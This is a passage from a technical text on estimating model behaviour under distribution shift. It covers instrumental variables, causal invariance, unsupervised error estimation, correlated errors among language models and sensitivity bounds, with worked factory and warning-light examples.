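Economists often want to know what would happen if someone changed x, and for this purpose the least-squares line can be badly wrong. Suppose a factory records each machine's monthly hours of maintenance, x, and of downtime, y. Managers give more maintenance to machines in poor condition (u = 1), but nobody records u. A lottery gives half of the machines an extra service visit (z = 1). The true relationships are

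x = 3 + 2z + 2u and y = 12 − 1.5x + 8u

and each combination of z and u describes a quarter of the machines:

| Extra visit, z | Poor condition, u (unrecorded) | Maintenance, x | Downtime, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 9.5 |

Least squares gives y = 6 + 0.5x, as if maintenance caused downtime. The line is still the best predictor while managers keep their current habits, because it gives the exact average downtime at each value of x.

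The lottery makes it possible to find the effect of maintenance on downtime. A variable such as z is called an instrument if it changes x, is unrelated to the unrecorded causes of y, and affects y only through x. Write v for y − a − bx. The moment conditions are E[v] = 0 and E[zv] = 0, so the line must pass through the average of each lottery group. Machines without the extra visit average 4 hours of maintenance and 10 of downtime, and machines with it average 6 and 7. The slope is therefore (7 − 10)/(6 − 4) = −1.5, and the line is y = 16 − 1.5x.

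Now suppose the factory gives every machine seven hours of maintenance. Average downtime falls to 5.5 hours, as the instrumental-variable line predicts, while the least-squares line still predicts 9.5.

| How the factory sets maintenance | Squared error, least squares | Squared error, instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|
| Managers decide, as in training | 8 | 16 |
| Seven hours for every machine | 32 | 16 |

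The instrumental-variable line has the same error in both rows because its errors come only from the condition of the machines. Under the old policy, its error is twice as large as it would be if the line accounted for heavily maintained machines tending to be in poor condition.

The developer can check that the lottery changes x, but not that it affects y only through x. If the visiting engineer also cleaned a filter, and this saved an hour of downtime, the estimated slope would be −2 instead of −1.5. The error would be far larger with a weak instrument: if the visit added only 0.1 hours of maintenance, the estimate would be −11.5. In both cases a line would still pass through the two group averages, so the data could not reveal the error.

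A second lottery, perhaps for technicians' overtime, would add a third moment condition. If the visits implied a slope of −2 and the overtime implied −1.5, the overidentification test would, with enough data, reject the conditions. But if technicians on overtime cleaned filters too, both lotteries could imply −2, and the conditions would pass the test. As with ensembles, disagreement proves that something is wrong, but the estimates may agree because they share an error. The test can also reject two valid instruments if maintenance helps some machines more than others and the lotteries affect different machines.

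Limited-information maximum likelihood, which Anderson and Rubin published in 1949, is an older way to use instruments. The researcher specifies the equation she cares about, here the one for downtime, and lets maintenance depend on the instruments through an unrestricted regression. She then maximises the likelihood as if the errors were normal. The method is called "limited-information" because she makes no assumptions about the rest of the system, such as how managers judge a machine's condition. With the single lottery above, this method also gives −1.5.

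### Relationships that are stable across environments

The slope of −1.5 holds under both maintenance policies because it describes what maintenance does to a machine. Causal invariance generalizes this idea to the assumption that an output's distribution given all of its direct causes should stay the same when something else in the system changes. A model based on this assumption is partially specified because it requires one stable relationship but does not specify the input distribution.

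Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the assumption to find causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, is the subset-by-subset testing mentioned earlier. They assume that there is a set S* of inputs for which, in every environment e,

yᵉ = μ + ⟨γ*, xᵉ⟩ + εᵉ

where only inputs in S* have nonzero coefficients in γ*, and the noise εᵉ is independent of those inputs and has the same distribution everywhere. An environment might be a hospital, a year or an experiment. The direct causes of y form such a set if no environment interferes with y itself and no hidden variable influences both y and its causes.

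For each subset of inputs, the method tests whether a regression on that subset has the same coefficients and noise in all environments. A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments. The method then reports the inputs that appear in every subset it did not reject.

With 5% tests, the probability that all the reported inputs belong to S* is at least 95%. This is because S* passes its test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, the inputs common to all passing subsets must be in S*.

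Suppose a machine's age affects its downtime, and downtime triggers alarms. The developer has plenty of data from two factories. In the first two columns below, the factories have machines of different ages.

| Inputs in the regression | Alarms set differently | Alarms set alike | Identical factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected | Rejected | Passes |
| Age | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Alarms | Rejected | Rejected | Passes |
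| Age and alarms | Rejected | Passes | Passes |
| Reported causes | Age | Age | None |

Identical factories provide no information about causes, so the method identifies none. When both factories set their alarms the same way, age and alarms together also pass the test and predict downtime better than age alone, so a developer might reasonably use both. If a third factory sets its alarms differently, her model will be wrong there, and no test on the first two factories could have revealed this. Even the relationship between age and downtime could change if the third factory bought its machines from another manufacturer.

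*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that, without data from the test environment, a method has to assume that the training and test environments share some invariance.

More environments help if the next one is effectively a random draw from the same population. In that case, the chance that any fixed relationship holds in 20 factories and then fails in the next is at most 1 in 21, because each of the 21 was equally likely to be the single exception. This replaces an assumption about the relationship with an assumption about how the factories were chosen, which a company expanding into a new country has little reason to believe.

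### Testing whether causal predictors generalise better

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested whether causal invariance helps in practice on 16 classification tasks, 14 of them from the TableShift benchmark. Nastl and Hardt sorted each task's inputs using published research. "Causal" inputs almost certainly influence the output and are hardly influenced by it. The larger "arguably causal" set adds inputs whose influence is plausible or runs in both directions. In predicting diabetes, for example, education and former smoking are causal, obesity is arguably causal, and high blood pressure is anti-causal, meaning that diabetes influences it.

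They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs were the most accurate in both the training and the new environments, up to statistical error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less between environments than that of models with causal inputs. Accuracy fell less with causal inputs in only one task, hospital mortality, because the model predicted the majority class. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with causal inputs did little more than predict the majority class.

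In all five tasks that had anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments. The researchers tried invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it returned causes in only one. They also drew 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were in predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested helped, even though that skill is clearly a cause.

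Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these, not that the theory is wrong. They also conclude that supporters of causal methods should supply real benchmarks on which the methods succeed.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the inputs labelled causal had the least stable relationships with the output. In the income task these included place of birth and race, while many non-causal inputs hardly shifted at all. They infer that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables interfered. Their own simulation uses

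y = ax + s · ⟨b, r⟩ + noise

where x is the causal input, r contains the other inputs, and s is 1 in training. Using all the inputs was better when s stayed at 1, and using x alone was better when s changed to −1.

If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the formula implies that a model with all of them has an excess squared error of (1 − s)² · ‖b‖² in deployment, while a model with x alone has s² · ‖b‖². Dropping r therefore reduces the error only when s is below 1/2, which means the relationship with r has lost more than half its strength. The simulation's equation generates y from both x and r, so the simulation is evidence about unstable inputs rather than non-causal ones.

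The reply explains the result but does not make the method work. Experts who consulted the research could not tell which relationships would be stable, and a developer choosing inputs for a new model would have the same problem.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result more specifically to differences between environments in hidden confounders, which can also break covariate shift. These differences can leave no stable relationship among the recorded variables. An input that has no effect on y can then still help predict it by carrying information about a hidden confounder. In the factory, a machine's serial number does not cause faults, but it may reveal the machine's age.

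In *When Shifts Happen*, the slides for a later presentation of this work, they compare accuracy outside the training environments with Nastl and Hardt's three sets of inputs:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst environment's risk) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
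| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREX (penalises differences in risk between environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method did worst with the causal inputs alone, but using all the inputs was not always better than using only the arguably causal ones. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation of the inputs on which the same classifier is best in every training environment, did much worse than ordinary training.

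### Choosing among candidates with a few labels

A developer with some deployment labels does not have to fully trust a causal assumption. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) studies linear regression with many training examples and few labelled deployment examples. Causal knowledge gives a list of input sets that might be invariant. In the paper's skin cancer example, one set contains only the causes of the disease, and another adds a symptom whose relationship to the disease may or may not have changed. The developer fits a model to each set using training data, then uses the deployment labels to choose between the models or combine them.

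Whether this works depends on the margin, the difference in deployment risk between the best candidate and the others. With n deployment labels and M candidates, a margin of order log(M)/n is enough, provided that the training set is large and the inputs have not shifted too far. If the margin is smaller, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate, even with two candidates and unlimited training data. Ordinary cross-validation may need a larger margin, of order 1/√n, so achieving the log(M)/n rate requires a more careful procedure. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a margin of 0.01 requires roughly 100 labels with the more careful procedure and may require roughly 10,000 with cross-validation.

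With d inputs, learning from deployment labels alone takes on the order of d/ε labels to reach an excess risk of ε. In favourable cases, using the candidates reduces this to the order of d. With 20 inputs and ε = 0.01, that means 20 labels instead of 2,000, again ignoring constants. Even if the causal assumption is false, the developer won't do much worse than she would with the deployment labels alone. Large shifts tend to produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the environments differ greatly.

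### Whether the approach scales

Amodei and colleagues asked whether partially specified models could handle complex tasks or would yield only simple models and conservative predictions. The evidence since then mostly supports the pessimistic answer. Ten years later, the theory of Kostin and colleagues still concerns linear regression, and Nastl and Hardt's causal predictors were often so conservative that they predicted the majority class.

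The stable part of the distribution is harder to identify in images and text. A method has to learn stable features from data, because a single pixel is not a cause in the way that a machine's age is. Nastl and Hardt cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments on image datasets, where no method designed for new environments, including invariant risk minimisation, systematically beat ordinary training. Nastl and Hardt also cite more promising results in classifying photographs of wild animals.

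A flexible model needs many moment conditions to determine its parameters, which also causes a statistical problem. Han and Phillips (2006), in *GMM with Many Moment Conditions*, let the number of conditions grow with the sample size and allow each to be weak, meaning it carries little information about the parameters. They show that the estimates still converge, but not necessarily to the true parameters.

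Two-stage least squares, a common form of GMM, shows how this can happen. It predicts x from the instruments and then regresses y on the predicted values. Suppose the developer of the maintenance model adds random numbers as instruments until she has as many instruments as machines. The first regression then reproduces x exactly, and the second gives the ordinary least-squares slope of +0.5 instead of −1.5. Each added moment condition is true, because the random numbers are unrelated to a machine's condition, but together they bring back the error that the lottery had removed.

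Moment methods are easier to use when there are few unknowns. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) uses them to estimate only a model's error, and the number of examples needed depends on the number of classes but not on the number of inputs.

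## Estimating a model's error without labels

A two-class image classifier may have millions of parameters, but two error rates, one for each class, describe its mistakes. Unsupervised risk estimation tries to find error rates like these from unlabelled deployment inputs, without modelling the inputs or the relationship p(y|x).

In *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010) stated the problem formally. They treat a classifier as a black box and model only the probability that it predicts each class for each true class. They assume the developer knows p(y), how common each class is in deployment. This is sometimes realistic, since health authorities publish disease rates and anyone can count how often each letter appears in English text. The calculation uses no training data, so a hospital could release its classifier and keep its patients' records private.

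Suppose there are two classes and the classifier is right with the same probability θ on both. If π is the known share of class 1 and s is the share of inputs for which the classifier predicts class 2, then

s = π · (1 − θ) + (1 − π) · θ, so θ = (π − s)/(2π − 1)

Donmez and colleagues simulated a model with a true accuracy of 75% and estimated that accuracy as 66%, 81% and 77% from 100, 250 and 500 unlabelled inputs, respectively.

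The formula does badly on the warning lights, where the model predicts a fault for a quarter of the deployment machines. Under label shift, 20% of them have a fault, and given that share, the formula estimates an accuracy of (0.8 − 0.25)/0.6, or 92%. The true figure is 85%. The estimate is too high because the model is less accurate on machines with a fault than on those without. Under covariate shift, 45% have a fault, and the formula gives an accuracy of 300%. Donmez and colleagues warn that its estimates can be misleading when accuracy differs between the classes. If each class has its own accuracy, there are two unknowns and only one observed share, so a single two-class classifier doesn't provide enough information to estimate both.

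The developer may also be wrong about p(y), since a national disease rate may not apply to a new hospital. In tests on text data, *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II* (2010) found that small errors in the assumed p(y) did little harm, but the approach became ineffective when the errors were large.

If the two classes are equally common, even the simple formula fails, because 2π − 1 is zero. A classifier with equal accuracy on both classes then predicts each class half the time, however accurate it is, so the developer needs more than one classifier to estimate its accuracy.

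### Error rates when nobody knows the right answer

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with mistakes in patient records. It shows how to estimate each observer's error rates by comparing the answers of several fallible observers, even when the true answers are unavailable.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the model out. It has a prevalence π_k for each class k, and an error matrix for each rater j, whose entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that the rater answers l when the truth is k. Given the true class, the raters err independently. The probability that J raters give the answers y₁, …, y_J to one item is therefore

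Σ π_k · θ₁(k, y₁) · θ₂(k, y₂) ··· θ_J(k, y_J), summing over the classes k

The EM algorithm looks for the prevalences and error matrices that make the observed answers most probable:

1. Guess the true class of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate the prevalences and error matrices as if the guesses were right.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate how probable each class is for each item.
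4. Repeat the second and third steps, now counting each item partly towards every class according to these probabilities, until the estimates settle.

A rater who often contradicts the others gets a high estimated error rate, so they have less influence in the next round. Pullin and colleagues point out that the algorithm often returns error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software uses a Bayesian version by default, with a prior that weakly favours raters being right.

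With two classes, the method needs at least three raters. Two raters produce four patterns of answers, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns, which are the prevalence of one class and two error rates per rater. Three raters produce eight patterns, which give seven independent numbers, and the model then has seven unknowns.

### Three classifiers with independent errors

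Suppose the two classes are equally common and the developer runs three classifiers on the same unlabelled inputs. Each classifier predicts each class half the time, so it must be equally accurate on both classes. The first and second classifiers agree on 74% of inputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the three accuracies. With two classes, two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent given the true label, the first two agree with probability

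a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Now write c = 2p − 1 for each classifier, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Multiplying out gives 2a₁₂ − 1 = c₁c₂, and the same holds for the other pairs:

c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32, c₂c₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64. If c₁ = 0.8, then c₂ = 0.6 and c₃ = 0.4, so the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

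But c₁ = −0.8 also solves the equations, and then the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Swapping the meanings of the two labels turns one solution into the other without changing any prediction, so the developer can't tell which is correct from unlabelled data, however much there is. The developer has to pick one classifier and assume that it is right more often than not. The signs of the products then determine whether the other two are as well.

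### Estimating a loss instead of an error rate

The same reasoning applies to a single model if three parts of it make separate predictions. Steinhardt and Liang assume that the input splits into three views, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which are independent given the correct label in deployment. They also assume that the model's loss is a sum over the views:

L = A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y)

Logistic regression with the log loss has this form. The model uses each view to score every class, adds each class's scores across the views, and converts the totals into probabilities. A(x) is the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A neural network has the same form if it processes the views separately and adds their outputs at the end. A(x) does not depend on the label, so the developer can average it over unlabelled inputs, and only the scores of the correct class remain unknown.

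To estimate them, Steinhardt and Liang define a conditional risk matrix M_v for each view. Its entry in row i and column j is the average score that view v gives to class i when the correct class is j. If the scores are simply votes, this is a confusion matrix, and the first classifier above would have 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. With π_j for the share of class j, the risk is

E[A(x)] − Σ π_j · [(M₁)_jj + (M₂)_jj + (M₃)_jj], summing over the classes j

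Independence provides the moment conditions for finding these matrices. Let h_v be the list of scores that view v gives to the k classes. Then

- E[h_v] = M_v π
- E[h_v h_wᵀ] = M_v diag(π) M_wᵀ for two different views v and w
- E[h₁(a) · h₂(b) · h₃(c)] = Σ π_j · (M₁)_aj · (M₂)_bj · (M₃)_cj for any three classes a, b and c

The left-hand sides are averages over unlabelled inputs. The third equation is needed because different matrices can produce the same averages for a pair of views. Steinhardt and Liang note that two views are not enough to identify the risk exactly.

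The estimation has four steps:

1. Calculate the averages on the left-hand sides from the unlabelled inputs.
2. Apply tensor decomposition, which splits the three-way table of averages into k simpler tables, one for each class. These give the columns of M₁, M₂ and M₃ and the class shares.
3. Decide which column belongs to which label, since the decomposition returns the classes in no particular order.
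4. Put the results into the formula for the risk.

The third step is to choose the assignment that gives the lowest risk, called the optimistic risk. Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible assignments, but a standard matching algorithm finds the best one quickly. The optimistic risk equals the true risk if the model's scores are matched to the right labels on average. If a model had learned to call threes eights and eights threes, the estimate would be far too low.

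The main theorem says how many unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the matrices and class shares to within ε, with probability 1 − δ:

m = poly(k, 1/π_min, 1/λ, τ) · log(2/δ)/ε²

Here poly is some polynomial, π_min is the share of the rarest class, and τ measures how large the scores tend to be. The dependence on the number of classes was roughly cubic in practice. The number of model parameters does not appear in the formula.

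The remaining quantity, λ, measures how well the weakest view distinguishes the classes. For the three classifiers it is 0.4, the value of c₃. If the third classifier were only 51% accurate, c₃ would be 0.02 and c₂c₃ would be 0.012. An estimate of that product from 1,000 inputs would have a standard error of about 0.03, so dividing by the estimate would give a meaningless answer.

### A guarantee without covariate shift

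The theorem does not involve the training distribution. The estimate remains valid as long as the three views are independent given the label in deployment, even if the relationship p(y|x) changes at every input, the training and deployment inputs have no overlap, and the model family is badly misspecified. Steinhardt and Liang present this independence condition as a contract of the kind Amodei and colleagues favoured.

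They tested the method on a modified version of the MNIST digits. To make an image, they chose a digit, picked three random pictures of it, and took every third pixel from each. The three sets of pixels are independent given the digit. They trained a model on 10,000 such images and estimated its risk on 10,000 others after changing the brightness of each pixel according to its distance from the centre. The estimates were accurate across the range of distortions they tried.

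They also used the method to retrain the model without new labels. The retrained model did worse than the original when the distortion was small, but much better when it was large. With only 300 labelled training images, the results were generally good but more variable.

The experiment confirms the algorithm works when its assumption is true. Neighbouring pixels in an ordinary handwritten digit belong to the same stroke, so splitting one picture into three sets of pixels would not produce independent views. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework.

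One extension of the method relaxes the assumption that the views are independent given the label. Suppose a faulty machine's heat, noise and vibration all depend on how severe the fault is. They are then correlated among faulty machines, but may be independent given which of three conditions the machine is in: sound, mildly faulty or severely faulty. The method can use these conditions in place of the two labels, provided that each view can distinguish all three, which a warning light that is only on or off could not.

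### When the classifiers fail together

Return to the three classifiers and suppose that, in deployment, 20% of inputs are of a new kind that all three get wrong. They behave as before on the other 80%. With two classes, classifiers that are all wrong also all agree, so the agreement rates rise from 74%, 66% and 62% to 79.2%, 72.8% and 69.6%. The same algebra now gives

c₁² = 0.584 · 0.456/0.392 ≈ 0.68

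and an estimated accuracy of 91% for the first classifier. Its true accuracy is 0.8 · 90% = 72%.

| Classifier | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy if all three are wrong on the new inputs | True accuracy if all three are right on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 72% | 92% |
| Second | 85% | 64% | 84% |
| Third | 78% | 56% | 76% |

The last column shows what went wrong. The agreement rates would be the same if the new inputs were so easy that all three classifiers got them right. Independence fails in that case too, but the estimates happen to be close.

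A fourth classifier provides a partial check, because there are then six agreement rates and only four accuracies. Suppose it is 60% accurate on the familiar inputs and also wrong on the new ones. The developer can estimate the first classifier's accuracy using each of the three pairs of other classifiers, and she gets 91%, 90% and 88%. With enough inputs, these differences would show that the errors are not independent. But all three estimates are at least 15 points too high.

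A developer can try to model the dependence, as Donmez and colleagues do by adding terms for interactions between pairs of classifiers, but this adds many more parameters to estimate. They report that assuming independence was often accurate enough on their real data. *Seed Word Selection for Weakly-Supervised Text Classification with Unsupervised Error Estimation* (2021), however, says that real datasets and classifiers violate most of the assumptions in this literature. It also describes a Bayesian method from 2016 whose estimates were usually within a few percent of the true accuracy. So the assumptions can be good enough on particular datasets, but a developer without labels can't tell whether hers is one of them.

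### Shared mistakes in language models

The errors of different language models are far from independent, which makes these methods less suitable for them than they seem. The methods are appealing because it is easy to put the same question to many models and expensive to have experts check the answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to about 12,000. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. In the first set this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

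Dawid and Skene's error matrices can account for a model that tends to choose option C, but not for a particular question on which all the models tend to give the same wrong answer. Such shared errors make the models look more accurate than they are.

Choosing models from different companies does not ensure that their errors differ. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

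Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that also counts how often models fail on the same questions. They calculate

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. The first two of the three classifiers have κ = 0 when their errors are independent and κ = 0.53 when they share the extra failures. Calculating the expected agreement takes labels, so this measure can reveal the problem on a benchmark but not in unlabelled deployment data.

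Goel and colleagues found that κ increased with accuracy across 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the increase. Both studies date from the first half of 2025 and did not measure the models now in use, which are considerably more capable. If the trend has continued, the mistakes of current models will be even more alike.

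Shared mistakes also distort a simpler form of label-free evaluation, which uses one model to grade another's answers. If the first of the three classifiers supplies the reference answers, the second classifier's score is the rate at which the two agree. With independent errors, the second scores 74%, below its true accuracy of 80%. With the shared failures, it scores 79%, although its true accuracy is only 64%.

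When Kim and colleagues used language models as answer keys, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend using true labels to calibrate the scores for each pair of judge and model.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

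### Using confidence in place of labels

Another approach needs only one model and uses its confidence. The simplest version estimates the model's accuracy as its average confidence on the deployment inputs. This works only if the model stays calibrated, and experiments by Ovadia and colleagues showed that calibration usually gets worse under shift.

Garg and colleagues, who proved that no method can work for every classifier and every shift, also proposed a practical estimator, average thresholded confidence. It works as follows:

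1. On held-out labelled data from the training distribution, find the threshold for which the share of inputs with lower confidence equals the model's error rate.
2. Report the share of deployment inputs below the same threshold as the deployment error rate.

If a model gets 10% of held-out examples wrong, the threshold is the 10th percentile of its confidence on the held-out set. If 18% of deployment inputs fall below that threshold, the estimated error rate is 18%. The estimate is correct as long as the share of inputs below the threshold still equals the error rate after the inputs change, even if the model isn't calibrated and the examples below the threshold aren't the ones it gets wrong.

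In 2022 this was a clear improvement. On new versions of the ImageNet test set, the estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The errors were much larger when a class contained kinds of object missing from its training examples. On the four datasets of this type, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, although the other methods tested did worse.

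Garg and colleagues prove that the estimator is consistent in a simple model with two features, one that always determines the label and one that is only correlated with it. The correlation may change in deployment, but the first feature must keep the same range of values within each class. If that range shrinks, the estimator overestimates accuracy.

This assumption differs from covariate shift, as the warning lights illustrate. The model's error rate in training is 20%, and it is less reliable when the light is off, which happens in half of the cases. With only two levels of confidence, no threshold counts exactly 20% of the machines as errors, but the developer could count a random 40% of the unlit machines instead. In deployment, three quarters of the lights are off, and the estimate becomes 0.75 · 0.4 = 30%. It depends only on how many lights are on, so it is the same whether the true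 error rate is 25% (under covariate shift), 15% (under label shift) or 40% (after the wiring fault).

### Agreement before and after a shift

Some estimators use agreement without assuming independent errors. One uses the disagreement between two networks trained with different random seeds as an estimate of their error rate. Suppose there are two classes and both networks are wrong on 10% of inputs. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18% of inputs, so the estimate would be nearly twice the true error rate. The estimate is correct only if half of each network's errors are shared. Networks often come close to this on ordinary test data, but the shared proportion need not stay the same after a shift.

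Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate the effect of the shift from many networks at once. Earlier research had found that if one plots many models' accuracies on shifted data against their accuracies on ordinary data, the points often lie close to a straight line. This requires a rescaling by the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal distribution. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement rates between pairs of neural networks often lie on almost the same line:

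Φ⁻¹(deployment agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(training agreement) + b

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can estimate a and b from unlabelled inputs and apply them to a network's known accuracy on the training distribution. For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement rates gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on ordinary images would have an estimated accuracy of 88.3% in fog, compared with 87.4% from the line through the true accuracies.

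A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each network's agreement with the others. The table gives the average errors, in percentage points, of ALine-D, average thresholded confidence and simple disagreement in Baek and colleagues' tests.

| Deployment data | ALine-D | Thresholded confidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images for CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| New images for ImageNet | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
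| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Cancer tissue | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

ALine-D and thresholded confidence did well on the first four datasets, but the last two were hard for all three methods. Baek and colleagues also found that thresholded confidence was generally inaccurate for networks that performed badly on the shifted data, the networks a developer most needs to identify.

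On the cancer and wildlife images, neither the accuracies nor the agreement rates lay close to a line. The developer can see the scatter in the agreement rates without labels, which gives her a useful warning. Versions of a single network saved during training can be enough for this check, instead of a large collection of networks.

Widely scattered agreement rates are a reason to distrust the estimate, but agreement rates that fall close to a line don't prove that the accuracies lie on the same line. For model types other than neural networks, Baek and colleagues found that agreement rates and accuracies often followed different lines. They do not claim that the lines always match for neural networks, and they leave open why the lines match when they do.

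A change in p(y|x) can also separate the two lines. Suppose a hospital adopts a stricter definition of a tumour, so that the correct label changes for 10% of its tissue images. The images and the networks' predictions stay the same, so the agreement rates and the estimated accuracy do too. But if the networks classified those images correctly under the old definition, their true accuracy falls by 10 points.

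## Guarantees that tolerate a limited violation or decline to predict

Sensitivity analysis assumes that p(y|x) changes by at most a stated amount, instead of assuming that it stays the same, and produces a range for the error rate. Unlabelled data could not reveal that the hospital's stricter definition of a tumour had changed 10% of the correct labels, but a developer who had allowed for such a change in advance could still have reported a range that contained the true error rate.

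A better estimator does not remove the need for a range. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) derive a statistically efficient estimator of deployment risk for hospitals that have labels only for the patients their doctors chose to test. The estimator assumes covariate shift, and as they simulated larger changes in p(y|x), it and all the others they tried became more biased.

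### Adding a margin to the error rate

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose that p0(y|x) and p*(y|x) are within a distance h of each other at every x. A wrong prediction at x is one such event, so its probability changes by at most h. Averaging over the deployment inputs gives

deployment error ≤ covariate-shift estimate + h

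and, by the same argument, the deployment error is at least the estimate minus h. For the warning lights, where the covariate-shift estimate is 25%, h = 0.1 gives a range of 15% to 35%. The upper end is possible. The model reaches it if the fault rate falls to 80% when the light is on and rises to 40% when it is off.

The margin can also vary by input, and the bound then uses its average over the deployment inputs. An input outside the training support gets a margin of 1.

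A fixed margin is crude for a model that rarely makes mistakes, since h = 0.1 allows an error rate of 1% to become 11%. An alternative is to limit the change in the odds of an error, which are e/(1 − e) for an error rate e. If the odds at each input can rise or fall by a factor of at most G, the error rate there must lie between

e/(e + G(1 − e)) and Ge/(1 − e + Ge)

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) applies the same formulas to a different comparison, between outcomes an institution recorded and those it did not. With G = 2, an error rate of 1% can rise to at most 2%, and one of 50% to at most 67%.

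In the warning-light example, the model is wrong on 10% of machines with lit lights and 30% of those with unlit lights. With G = 2, these rates can rise to 18% and 46% or fall to 5% and 18%. A quarter of the machines in deployment have lit lights, so the overall error rate is between about 15% and 39%. The last column of the table uses a stricter assumption, that the odds of a fault change by the same factor for lit and unlit machines.

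| Limit G | Error rate if the odds of error change separately at each input | Error rate if one factor multiplies the odds of a fault everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (covariate shift) | 25% | 25% |
| 1.3 | 21% to 30% | 22% to 29% |
| 2 | 15% to 39% | 18% to 36% |
| 3 | 10% to 48% | 16% to 43% |
| 6 | 5% to 64% | 15% to 54% |

Covering the ordinary events considered earlier requires fairly large values of G. The wiring fault raises the fault rate of unlit machines from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3, so G = 2 is slightly too small to cover it. Label shift requires G = 6, because it multiplies the odds of an error by 6 when the light is on and divides them by 6 when the light is off. The true error rate is then 15%, but a developer who allows for changes that large has to report a range of 5% to 64%.

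These ranges do not shrink with more data. Every value in them is compatible with the training data, the deployment inputs and the stated limit. Mansouri proves the corresponding result for the average loss in the worst cases.

The meaning of "a factor of 2" depends on what it multiplies. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) limits the ratio of the two probabilities of each outcome instead of the odds. For the warning lights, a factor of 2 would then give a range of 12.5% to 50%. The paper also warns against limiting only the change in the average outcome, because the rest of the distribution could then change so much that the bounds become useless.

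The odds version also has a weakness. If the model never errs at some input in training, its odds of error there are zero and stay zero for every finite G. A developer with a very accurate model would therefore get a narrow range mainly because of how she chose to measure the change.

### Choosing the limit

Unlabelled deployment data cannot supply G, so the limit has to come from somewhere else.

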